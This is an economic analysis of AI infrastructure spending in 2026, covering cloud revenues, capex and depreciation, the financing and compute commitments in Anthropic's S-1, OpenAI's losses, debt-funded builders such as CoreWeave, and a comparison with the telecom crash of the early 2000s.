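The three largest cloud businesses together took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS) rose 39 percent to $46.0 billion, and its operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Microsoft's Azure revenue rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Google Cloud grew fastest. Its revenue rose 103 percent to $30.7 billion and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

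Not all of this revenue is a lasting return on data centers. Google Cloud's revenue includes one-time sales of its own AI chips as complete systems. The companies also buy from each other, so adding up their revenues overstates what the group earns from outsiders. Amazon's new cloud customers in the quarter, for example, included Meta and Oracle. Other customers are AI developers such as OpenAI, whose ability to keep paying is less certain than a bank's or a retailer's.

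Demand seems to extend beyond the current quarter. Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future services, according to its *FY27 Q1* results, and AWS's customers have signed for $578 billion.

Meta sells advertising, so its return is harder to see. Its advertising revenue rose from $50.1 billion to $63.1 billion in a year. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) attributes this to 10 percent more ads shown and a 14 percent higher average price, while the number of daily users rose only 3 percent. Better AI recommendations could produce this pattern by keeping people on the apps longer and matching ads to them more closely, but so could a strong advertising market or a decision to show more ads per page. The published figures are not enough to separate these causes. Excluding a $9.9 billion legal charge, Meta's expenses rose 36 percent, faster than its revenue,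 and its operating income rose 11 percent.

### How a company can be profitable and short of cash

Alphabet's operating income rose 30 percent in the quarter when its free cash flow fell to minus $9.1 billion. Free cash flow subtracts the full price of a data center when the company pays it, whereas operating income subtracts the price gradually, as depreciation, over the years the company expects to use the asset. Alphabet's capex was $51.4 billion, but its depreciation was only $8.4 billion, mostly on older and smaller purchases.

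Alphabet's depreciation will grow. About 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years, and the rest goes to data centers with lives of seven to 40 years. If we assume 20 years is typical for the data centers, one quarter's purchases add about $1.6 billion to depreciation in every later quarter until the servers are six years old. If Alphabet kept buying at this rate, each quarter's purchases would add the same amount, and depreciation would eventually reach $51.4 billion a quarter. Its operating income before depreciation is now about $49 billion a quarter, so it would make a loss unless that income grew.

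Shorter chip lives would bring that point closer. If servers lasted three years, each quarter's purchases would add about $3 billion to quarterly depreciation. A server can become obsolete while it still works, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. If that happens before the end of the six years a company assumed, the company will have overstated its profits in the early years. Microsoft is considerably exposed because about three-quarters of its $45.2 billion of capex, including leases, went to short-lived assets such as memory chips.

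Accounting profit can therefore weaken the economic brake for several years, because operating income still looks healthy long after free cash flow would have started to worry a board.

### Does the return cover replacement?

We can estimate ρ very roughly. Analysts expect the five companies' annual operating cash flow to rise by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web. The companies will have spent at least $1,200 billion on capex in 2025 and 2026, so each dollar of capex corresponds to up to 28 cents of additional cash a year. Amazon's actual results are similar. Its operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion in the year to September 2026, after about $116 billion of capex in the year before, or 32 cents per dollar. Since the companies' capex now exceeds their operating cash flow, we can treat all of the additional cash as reinvested.

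These estimates are probably too high, because shopping, advertising and ordinary software would have grown without AI.

In Caspary's form of the model, the build-up is self-financing if this return covers upkeep. With Alphabet's mix of assets, replacing equipment as it wears out costs about 13 cents a year per dollar of capacity if servers last six years, and 23 cents if they last three. A return of 28 cents covers either. But if AI accounts for only half of the growth in cash flow, the return is 14 cents, which barely covers replacement at six years and falls well short at three. Whether the build-up is self-financing could therefore depend on how long the current generation of chips stays useful, which nobody yet knows.

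Timing adds to the uncertainty. A data center earns nothing while it is under construction, so a company that doubles its capex every year always has much of its capital idle, and its accounts will understate the eventual return. On the other hand, a shortage of computing power is keeping prices high, and they may fall once the new capacity opens.

### What has limited the spending

The companies' own cash does not appear to have limited their spending up to the third quarter of 2026. Capex at the four largest grew faster over the past year than the 70 percent trend, even as coverage fell below 1, and the companies expect to spend more in 2027. Microsoft spent less than planned, but only because of the late deliveries. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded its available capacity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that the company installs an AI chip about every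 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast as it is installed.

Jassy also said that Amazon has to invest to keep its lead, so fear of rivals plays some part alongside customer demand. Both push spending up, and we cannot tell from the accounts how much of the increase belongs to k and how much to ρ.

The companies spent more than their operating cash flow, which had looked like a natural limit in the equations. They could do so because they had savings and could raise money from outside, both of which increase C₀, the part of Caspary's budget that does not depend on capability. Meta, for example, has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), enough to cover almost ten years of quarterly deficits the size of its latest one. Savings protect Amazon much less, because its deficit in the quarter was sixteen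 times larger.

If a brake appears, it may act slowly because companies commit to purchases in advance. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, about five times its operating cash flow over the previous year. Spending under such contracts reflects what the company believed when it signed them, a lag similar to the delayed reactions in Faria and Martynyuk's model.

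### The cost to the wider economy

Richardson's fatigue came from a whole country giving up civilian goods for arms. AI data centers also use labor, materials and credit that other industries could have used. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates the data centers' effect on US output with the Federal Reserve's large-scale model of the economy. He counts only spending on data centers and their equipment above the 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and he assumes that imports supply three-quarters of it. He estimates that the extra spending alone raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. When he includes the stock market boom that came with it, the estimated gain in GDP is about 0.6 percent.

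The 0.3 percent gain in output is close to the part of the spending that American firms and workers supply, about 0.33 percent of GDP out of a total of 1.3 percent. On balance, then, the build-up displaced little other domestic output. This resembles the IMF's finding that peacetime military booms have a multiplier of about 1, but the comparison is tentative because Furman's result comes from one model and depends on the assumed import share.

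Private investment other than in computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Adjusted for costs, factory construction fell by 22 percent in a year and office construction by 13 percent. The economy was already near full employment when the boom began, so extra demand from data centers tends to raise interest rates, which hurts housing in particular. But factory and office construction also face other problems, and Furman does not claim that data centers caused the whole decline. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that prices have risen for direct inputs such as memory chips, and that AI has so far had only a small effect on productivity.

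US investment in data centers is now comparable in size to military spending. Furman puts total US investment in data centers and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. US defense spending has been roughly 3 percent of GDP in the mid-2020s and was 6.7 percent in 1986. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that planned data center construction would require an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the US now spends on defense or than the railroads or highways took.

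But the same share of GDP can impose different burdens. The armed forces spend much of their budget on American wages and suppliers, whereas most of the cost of a data center goes to imported equipment. The burden also falls on different people. A government that overspends on arms may have to answer to the voters whose taxes it raised, but a builder who drops a housing project because interest rates are too high has no say in Amazon's budget. In the equation used for the Soviet Union, α = wb, w is close to zero for a cloud company because it gives almost no weight to costs that fall on others. Even a serious drain on the economy would therefore do little to slow its spending unless the people bearing the cost found a way to obstruct it.

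## Anthropic's accounts as a test of self-financing

The cloud companies also earn money from shopping and advertising, which makes it hard to see how much of their AI spending is covered by AI revenue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has no older business to draw on. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay for each token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, and the rest comes from subscriptions. Its accounts are therefore a more direct test of whether frontier AI covers its own costs. Anthropic made them public on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its stock market listing. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results.

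### Revenue and running costs

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. The table compares revenue with operating expenses, in billions of dollars. The quarterly figures come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and the half-year figures from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The coverage ratio here is revenue divided by operating expenses.

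| Period | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating result | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 3.3 | −2.1 | 0.36 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 6.4 | −1.7 | 0.74 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 17.5 | −0.6 | 0.97 |

The second quarter of 2026 was the only profitable one of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

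The fall in computing costs relative to revenue explains most of the improvement in Anthropic's accounts since 2025. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that computing and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of it a year later. Anthropic had committed to much of this capacity in advance, so the cost of that capacity did not rise with demand, and each unit brought in more revenue as customers arrived.

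Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so its expenses include rent that suppliers set to recover the cost of their data centers. A ratio near 1 is therefore a harder standard to meet than positive operating cash flow at a cloud company, because operating cash flow excludes the cost of the company's data centers.

### Why coverage fell below 1

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Computing under the short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million.

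The non-cash charges are enough to explain the swing from profit to loss. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating result that excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges. By that measure, its margin fell from 19 to 15 percent, but its profit rose from about $2.2 billion to about $2.5 billion. The excluded charges must therefore have grown by about $1.9 billion, more than the $1.5 billion swing in the operating result. Stock-based pay costs shareholders by diluting their stakes, but it doesn't use up money that could buy computing.

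The fall in the margin matters more for self-financing. Without the excluded charges, each extra dollar of revenue came with 59 cents of extra cost in the second quarter and 93 cents in the third. If the return ρ were constant, that figure would have stayed the same. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, though, and expensive short-term computing may explain much of the increase.

The premium on short-term computing is a cost of growing quickly, whereas Richardson's fatigue is a cost of being large. We can represent it by multiplying the left side of his equation by 1 + c, where c is the extra cost of growing at speed:

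(1 + c) dx/dt = ky − (α − ρ)x + g

The premium on short-term capacity slows growth but doesn't change the resting level. If short-term capacity costs 50% more than long-term capacity, Anthropic could have saved about $1.7 billion in the quarter by ordering earlier, and its coverage would have been about 1.07.

The price cuts are roughly as large as the operating loss, though lower prices may have brought in some of the quarter's extra usage. OpenAI was cutting prices aggressively in the same period. *Power Couple?* describes this effect, in which an additional competitor lowers the return on everyone's capability.

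### The $104 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, while its operating loss was $1.3 billion. Most of the difference comes from revaluing its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender pays $1 billion for a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the share price triples, Anthropic owes shares worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. These revaluations made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half.

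The net loss therefore grew because investors valued the company more highly. This increase belongs in neither α nor ρ, but the same optimism makes outside money easier to raise.

Despite the net loss, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money since it was founded in 2021.

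### Thirteen years of revenue

The amendment of November 2 put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. But the payments run until 2045, and their timing matters more than the total.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from a further amendment on November 10, which raised the total slightly. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, a little more than its annualized revenue. Another $381 billion is due by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. The remainder averages about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045, though Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts before then.

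To make computing payments of $117 billion a year while keeping them at the current 55 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $213 billion, about three times its third-quarter rate. It could conceivably reach that level, since revenue grew by 47 percent in that quarter and Sacra, a research firm, estimates that annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. But growth had slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter, and Anthropic warns investors that revenue may not keep growing.

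Anthropic's customers thus pay for roughly the capacity it uses now, but not yet for the larger capacity it has ordered. It is debatable which costs count as growth. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, only a minority of Anthropic's computing expenditure in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and much of the rest presumably went to research and training. A company without rivals could stop that work and make a large profit, but if Anthropic did so, its customers could move to a competitor with better models. For Anthropic, training is therefore closer to upkeep than to growth.

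Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while many of its computing bills are fixed. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), an unofficial tally, classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Anthropic can still end the largest ones if a supplier seriously breaches them. In Caspary's terms, the contracts fix upkeep M for years, while r, the income from each unit, can fall within weeks.

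Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company will lose customers to competitors if it has too little capacity, while its revenue may not cover the bills if it has too much. He said in December 2025 that the company bases its plans on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

Investors have given Anthropic a lot of time to find out which error it has made. It had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, including an unused credit line. Anthropic (2026) reports that its listing then raised $91.6 billion and a separate sale of shares to business partners raised $26.0 billion, both before fees, which brings the total to about $264 billion. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and costs other than computing were $20 to 30 billion a year, the company's cumulative shortfall by the end of 2030 would be about $250 to 290 billion, close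 to what it has available. Even with no growth, its budget ceiling might not force it to cut back until about 2030.

### Suppliers who are also investors

Seven partners that make chips or rent out computing power bought the $26.0 billion of shares: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC. Anthropic in turn has promised three cloud companies minimum payments of about $276 billion, which it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

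Circular financing of this kind can make AI look more self-financing than it is. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the money renting that company's servers. The cloud company gets its cash back as revenue and keeps the shares. The developer gets its computing without needing a customer, because on the companies' combined accounts the cloud company has paid for its own servers.

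This mostly distorts the suppliers' accounts. Anthropic records their investments as capital, so the money doesn't raise its revenue or its coverage ratio. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but these companies are mainly reselling Claude to other businesses. The earlier estimate that cloud companies earn about 28 cents a year on each dollar of capex is more likely to be distorted, because it counts whatever developers pay them, wherever the developers got the money.

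Some of Anthropic's financing depends on growth. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding depends on milestones. Such money acts like extra income per unit while revenue grows, but stops if revenue misses the target. Anthropic's budget ceiling could then fall just when it most needed outside money.

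Broadcom's arrangement delays the brake in another way. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of rent would become about $1.56 billion of debt in five years. Rent covered by notes still counts as an expense but uses no cash at the time, so operating cash flow can look healthier than the business is.

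Outsiders cannot easily trace all of these links. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides name each other in only four. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differ by $15.7 billion.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic and also compete with it for users. Richardson did not consider a country that helps pay for its rival's battleships. In his equations, this support would act like a larger k, because Anthropic builds more when its rivals are richer, though not out of fear.

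### OpenAI at half coverage

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted coverage therefore improved from 0.40 to 0.48, while Anthropic's equivalent ratio fell from 1.23 to 1.18.

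These figures come from press reports of investor documents because OpenAI has no public filing. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, and warns against treating that loss as cash spent. Cash use could be lower if suppliers accept later payment, or higher if OpenAI pays in advance or buys equipment.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Counting the full value adds the same amount to revenue and expenses, which moves their ratio toward 1. But even adding $2 billion to both would raise OpenAI's adjusted ratio only to 0.52.

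Each dollar from investors supports more spending when revenue covers a larger share of the total. If revenue covers a share s of spending, each dollar a year from investors supports 1 / (1 − s) dollars of spending. With stock-based pay included, OpenAI's coverage is about 0.43, so a dollar supports $1.70 of spending. At Anthropic's coverage of 0.97, a dollar supports about $31, but this would fall to $10 if coverage fell to 0.9. The calculation also assumes that additional capacity earns as much as existing capacity.

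OpenAI nevertheless kept expanding. AIStockWire puts OpenAI's computing contracts at $730.4 billion, more than the $671.5 billion it counts for Anthropic, although it found no cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. So far, OpenAI has been able to compete with Anthropic while covering less than half of its own costs, even though Anthropic nearly breaks even.

### A delay for security and alignment

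In an essay published on November 30, ten days after Anthropic announced that its listing had closed, Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The main reasons for the delay were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei added that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision.

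This is his own account, and a company that pays a premium for scarce computing also has a commercial reason to wait. But a shortage of money is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic raised $117.6 billion that same month. The delay also saves little money, because Anthropic owes cloud companies minimum payments either way. Revenue might even rise if some of the idle training capacity can serve customers.

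Anthropic's legal structure makes such a decision easier. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, and the founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot vote to speed the company up, or to make it cut spending if the build-up loses money, though they can refuse to buy more shares.

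In Richardson's equations, a six-week pause delays one side's growth by six weeks and leaves α, ρ and k unchanged. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

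## Borrowing, investors and the telecom crash of the early 2000s

Anthropic had enough money in November 2026 to postpone a training run by choice, but most of the largest data center builders no longer cover their costs from their own businesses and need outside funding. If lenders and shareholders grow less willing to provide it as costs rise, they could restrain spending as fatigue does in Richardson's arms race model. By early December they had made financing very expensive for the weakest builders, while the largest had barely changed their plans. This early response may not be a good guide to what comes next. In the telecom boom of 1996 to 2002, carriers kept spending heavily for more than a year after their share prices peaked.

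### How much the builders borrow

The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. It is also more than a third of the roughly $800 billion in capital spending that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for the largest companies this year. AI companies, including chip makers and data center operators, are borrowing more than the British government.

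Bonds are only part of what the companies owe. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank puts their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit. This figure is a total of obligations, not a forecast of losses.

Some of the borrowing happens outside the companies' own accounts. Fitzgerald describes data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, in which Meta owns a 20 percent share. Meta will put in about $8 billion, outside investors will provide the other $33 billion, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Builders often place such a project in a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one asset and carries its debt. Much of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds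 instead of banks or bond buyers. The arrangement lets Meta replace a large upfront cost with smaller annual payments that start well after it decides to build.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is more likely to spread to others, though it says spillovers between markets have been limited so far. Opacity probably weakens the brake at first, because lenders who cannot see everything a company owes will tend to charge it too little interest. They may then overreact when they discover the full amount.

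The report also suggests that AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. This would resemble Richardson's fatigue, since the build-up would raise its own costs as it grew. But governments and home buyers would also pay the higher rates, and Amazon can afford them more easily than most borrowers.

The need for outside money will probably last for years. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with recovery only by 2029, for each of the six companies as well as for the group. S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue will accelerate and capex growth will slow in 2028. Microsoft, the strongest company, still had a surplus in the third quarter, so the forecast may be too pessimistic about it. If the forecast is right about the others, their plans depend on lenders and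 shareholders remaining willing to fund them for about three years.

Oracle has the least room to borrow more among the large companies. *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confidence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026. The Next Web reported that in July Oracle's credit rating was one notch above junk, the category below investment grade. Many pension funds and insurers can hold few junk bonds or none, so Oracle could lose a large group of lenders after a single downgrade.

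### CoreWeave's interest bill

CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI and has no older business to support it. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had about $46.9 billion of debt on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026. In the third quarter, its interest expense was $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million, and it lost $709 million.

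At that rate, CoreWeave pays about 7 percent of its debt in interest each year. Its revenue grew by 168 percent over the year and its interest bill by 173 percent, so interest was about 23 percent of revenue in both years. The interest bill grew roughly in proportion to the size of the company, as fatigue does in Richardson's equation.

If a builder borrows a share d of the price of each unit at an interest rate i, its net burden is α + di − ρ. The generous estimate for the cloud companies was a return of 28 cents a year on each dollar of capacity. Replacing worn-out equipment takes 13 cents of that if servers last six years, which leaves 15 cents. A builder that borrows the whole price at 7 percent keeps 8 cents after interest. At 15 percent it keeps nothing, and it can't build another data center until someone puts in more money.

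CoreWeave faced roughly that change in October. The yield on its bonds due in 2031 briefly passed 16 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026), and its shares fell by more than a quarter in five trading days. A bond's yield is the annual return to a buyer at the current price, so it indicates what the company would have to pay on new bonds, though interest on most of its existing bonds stays the same. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) called the episode one of the deepest crises of investor confidence in the AI build-out so far.

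Interest rates were also rising for reasons largely unrelated to CoreWeave. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5.30 percent that month, the highest since 2002, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). CoreWeave's yield was still more than ten points higher, which means that investors saw a serious risk of default.

In November CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027 "at current yields". High yields seem to have acted as a brake on this kind of borrowing, but the company still raised its 2026 capex plan that day to between $37 billion and $39 billion, almost three times its expected revenue. It had other sources of money. During the third quarter it sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes and closed a $2.6 billion loan, and it was negotiating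 another loan, tied to customer contracts, at 7 to 7.5 percent. That is about half the yield on its junk bonds, because the lenders would rely on the customers' promises to pay as well as CoreWeave's.

CoreWeave's customers are also paying in advance. They provided $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than the company's operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*), and CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more within three months. Its customers have included Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Lenders who refused to lend on CoreWeave's own credit may therefore be financing it indirectly through companies they trust more, or through OpenAI, which spends twice what it earns.

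### Did the companies cut their plans?

If investors were acting as a brake, companies should have lowered their spending plans as raising money became more expensive. The table lists each company's planned capex for 2026, in billions of dollars as compiled by Fitzgerald, and the response to its October results. 王 reports the responses for Amazon and Microsoft.

| Company | January | July | October | Investors' response in October |
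|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | shares down almost 7% at one point after hours |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | shares down 12.6% on October 29 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | shares down 7% on October 22 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 | favorable |
| All four | about 630–660 | 720–745 | 720–740 | |

The midpoint of the combined plans rose by about 14 percent between January and July, then fell by 0.3 percent by October. Only Microsoft cut its plan, by $5 billion, and it attributed the cut to other companies delivering computing capacity late. Meta raised the lower end of its range by the same amount. None of the four companies cut its plan for lack of money.

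Alphabet's shares had their worst day since they began trading more than twenty years earlier. The fall erased nearly $500 billion of market value (Miller, 2026, *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*), about two and a half times the company's planned capital spending for the year. Investors were reacting partly to slower growth than analysts had expected and partly to the cost of AI.

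The companies published their October plans before these falls, so the table cannot show how they responded to them, but it does show that several months of rising interest rates had little effect. Alphabet's case is slightly more informative, because it reported six days after Meta's drop, kept its plan and still expected a significant increase in 2027. Meta gave no figure for 2027, which could reflect caution or an unfinished budget. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" that year, and Jassy told analysts, "We can fund this plan." The next round of results, early in 2027, will be a better test.

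CoreWeave's record is better evidence for now because it raised its planned spending after its crisis. Tesla's is weak evidence for the opposite. It lowered its planned capex for 2026 from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion, according to 王, in a quarter when its profit fell by 43 percent. But its budget also covers factories and robots, so the change may have little to do with the cost of AI.

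A lower share price doesn't take cash from a company that isn't selling shares. It makes issuing shares a more expensive way to raise money and reduces the value of the stock awards that keep employees. Executives may also lose their jobs if shareholders can vote them out, but the founders control the votes at Alphabet and Meta. Phillips notes that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. In the notation α = wb, the cost b to shareholders can be large while the weight w that the company gives it stays small.

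Investors were also still funding AI. A few weeks after Alphabet's fall, they bought $117.6 billion of new shares in Anthropic. They seem to have become choosier about which companies to support, which could shift spending between companies without reducing the total.

### The telecom boom and crash

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone markets to new competitors just as internet use was becoming widespread. Carriers such as Global Crossing, Qwest and Level 3 laid fiber-optic cable across continents and under oceans. The industry widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, a claim that came largely from WorldCom, one of the biggest carriers. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, found that it was doubling about once a year. Traffic that doubles every hundred days grows more than twelvefold in a year, and after three years it needs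 a network about 250 times as large as traffic that doubles yearly.

The new carriers paid for their networks with shares, bank loans and bonds, many of them junk bonds. Equipment makers also lent their customers the money to buy equipment. Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised about $8 billion of such credit by 2000. These loans made sales look healthy for as long as the customers could borrow. Similarly, money that cloud companies invest in AI developers can return to the cloud companies as revenue.

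Technology stocks peaked in March 2000. Several carriers had built along the same routes, and better equipment allowed each fiber to carry many more signals, so prices collapsed and the carriers' revenue could not cover the interest on their debt. Lucent refused to lend more to Winstar, a heavily indebted carrier, which filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Global Crossing followed in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July was the largest in American history at the time. The company had already admitted booking billions of dollars of running costs as capital spending to inflate its profits.

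American carriers' capital spending reached about $120 billion in 2000. It slipped only a little in 2001, then dropped steeply to below $60 billion by 2003. At the end of 2000, share prices had been falling for nine months, yet investment that year was a record. The carriers had already signed contracts, and some still had cash from earlier bond sales. The cloud companies have much larger commitments today, so a lag of a year or more between falling share prices and falling investment would not be surprising.

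The cable survived the crash. Estimates from around 2002 put the share of fiber in use below 5 percent. That figure exaggerates the waste, because carriers laid spare strands on purpose, since digging a trench costs far more than putting extra strands in it. New owners bought whole networks for a fraction of what they had cost, and shareholders and lenders bore most of the losses. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, owned by Singapore's state investment fund, paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of Global Crossing, which had listed assets of about $22 billion when it went bankrupt. WorldCom shed most of its debt in court, took the name MCI, and later became part of Verizon. Internet traffic grew throughout, and the cheap capacity helped make video and cloud computing affordable.

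### Where the comparison fails

The carriers built far ahead of demand, whereas Amazon and Microsoft say that customers take up new capacity almost as soon as it opens. The difference is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI pays for much of its computing with investors' money. A data center that is full this year could lose a large customer the next if investors stop funding that customer.

A stronger difference is who is spending. According to CFO Dive, S&P Global thinks the AI boom is not yet as financially fragile as the dot-com boom was, because the biggest spenders still make large profits, though they have less spare cash than before. Amazon could stop building and live off its retail business and existing data centers, while Global Crossing had no similar business to fall back on. CoreWeave is much more like the carriers of 2000, and Oracle is somewhere in between.

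Fiber also lasts for decades, while companies depreciate AI servers over about six years. A glut of chips would help whoever bought them cheaply in the first few years, but the chips would not remain useful to a later generation as the cable did. Buildings and grid connections would last longer, but servers and networking equipment make up about two-thirds of Alphabet's infrastructure spending.

The carriers' glut grew worse when new equipment multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground, and AI companies are similarly finding ways to do more with the same chips. Fitzgerald quotes Meta telling analysts that it expects Muse, its AI system, to become more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year. If use grows by less than that, some of Meta's capacity will become surplus. Lower prices may well attract enough new use to fill it, but telecom executives believed the same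 about bandwidth, and demand took years to catch up.

### Why a financing limit acts suddenly

Interest adds steadily to the yearly cost, a little for each additional dollar of debt, and we can include it in the fatigue coefficient. A loss of confidence instead reduces C₀, the part of Caspary's budget that comes from outside, and can do so within days.

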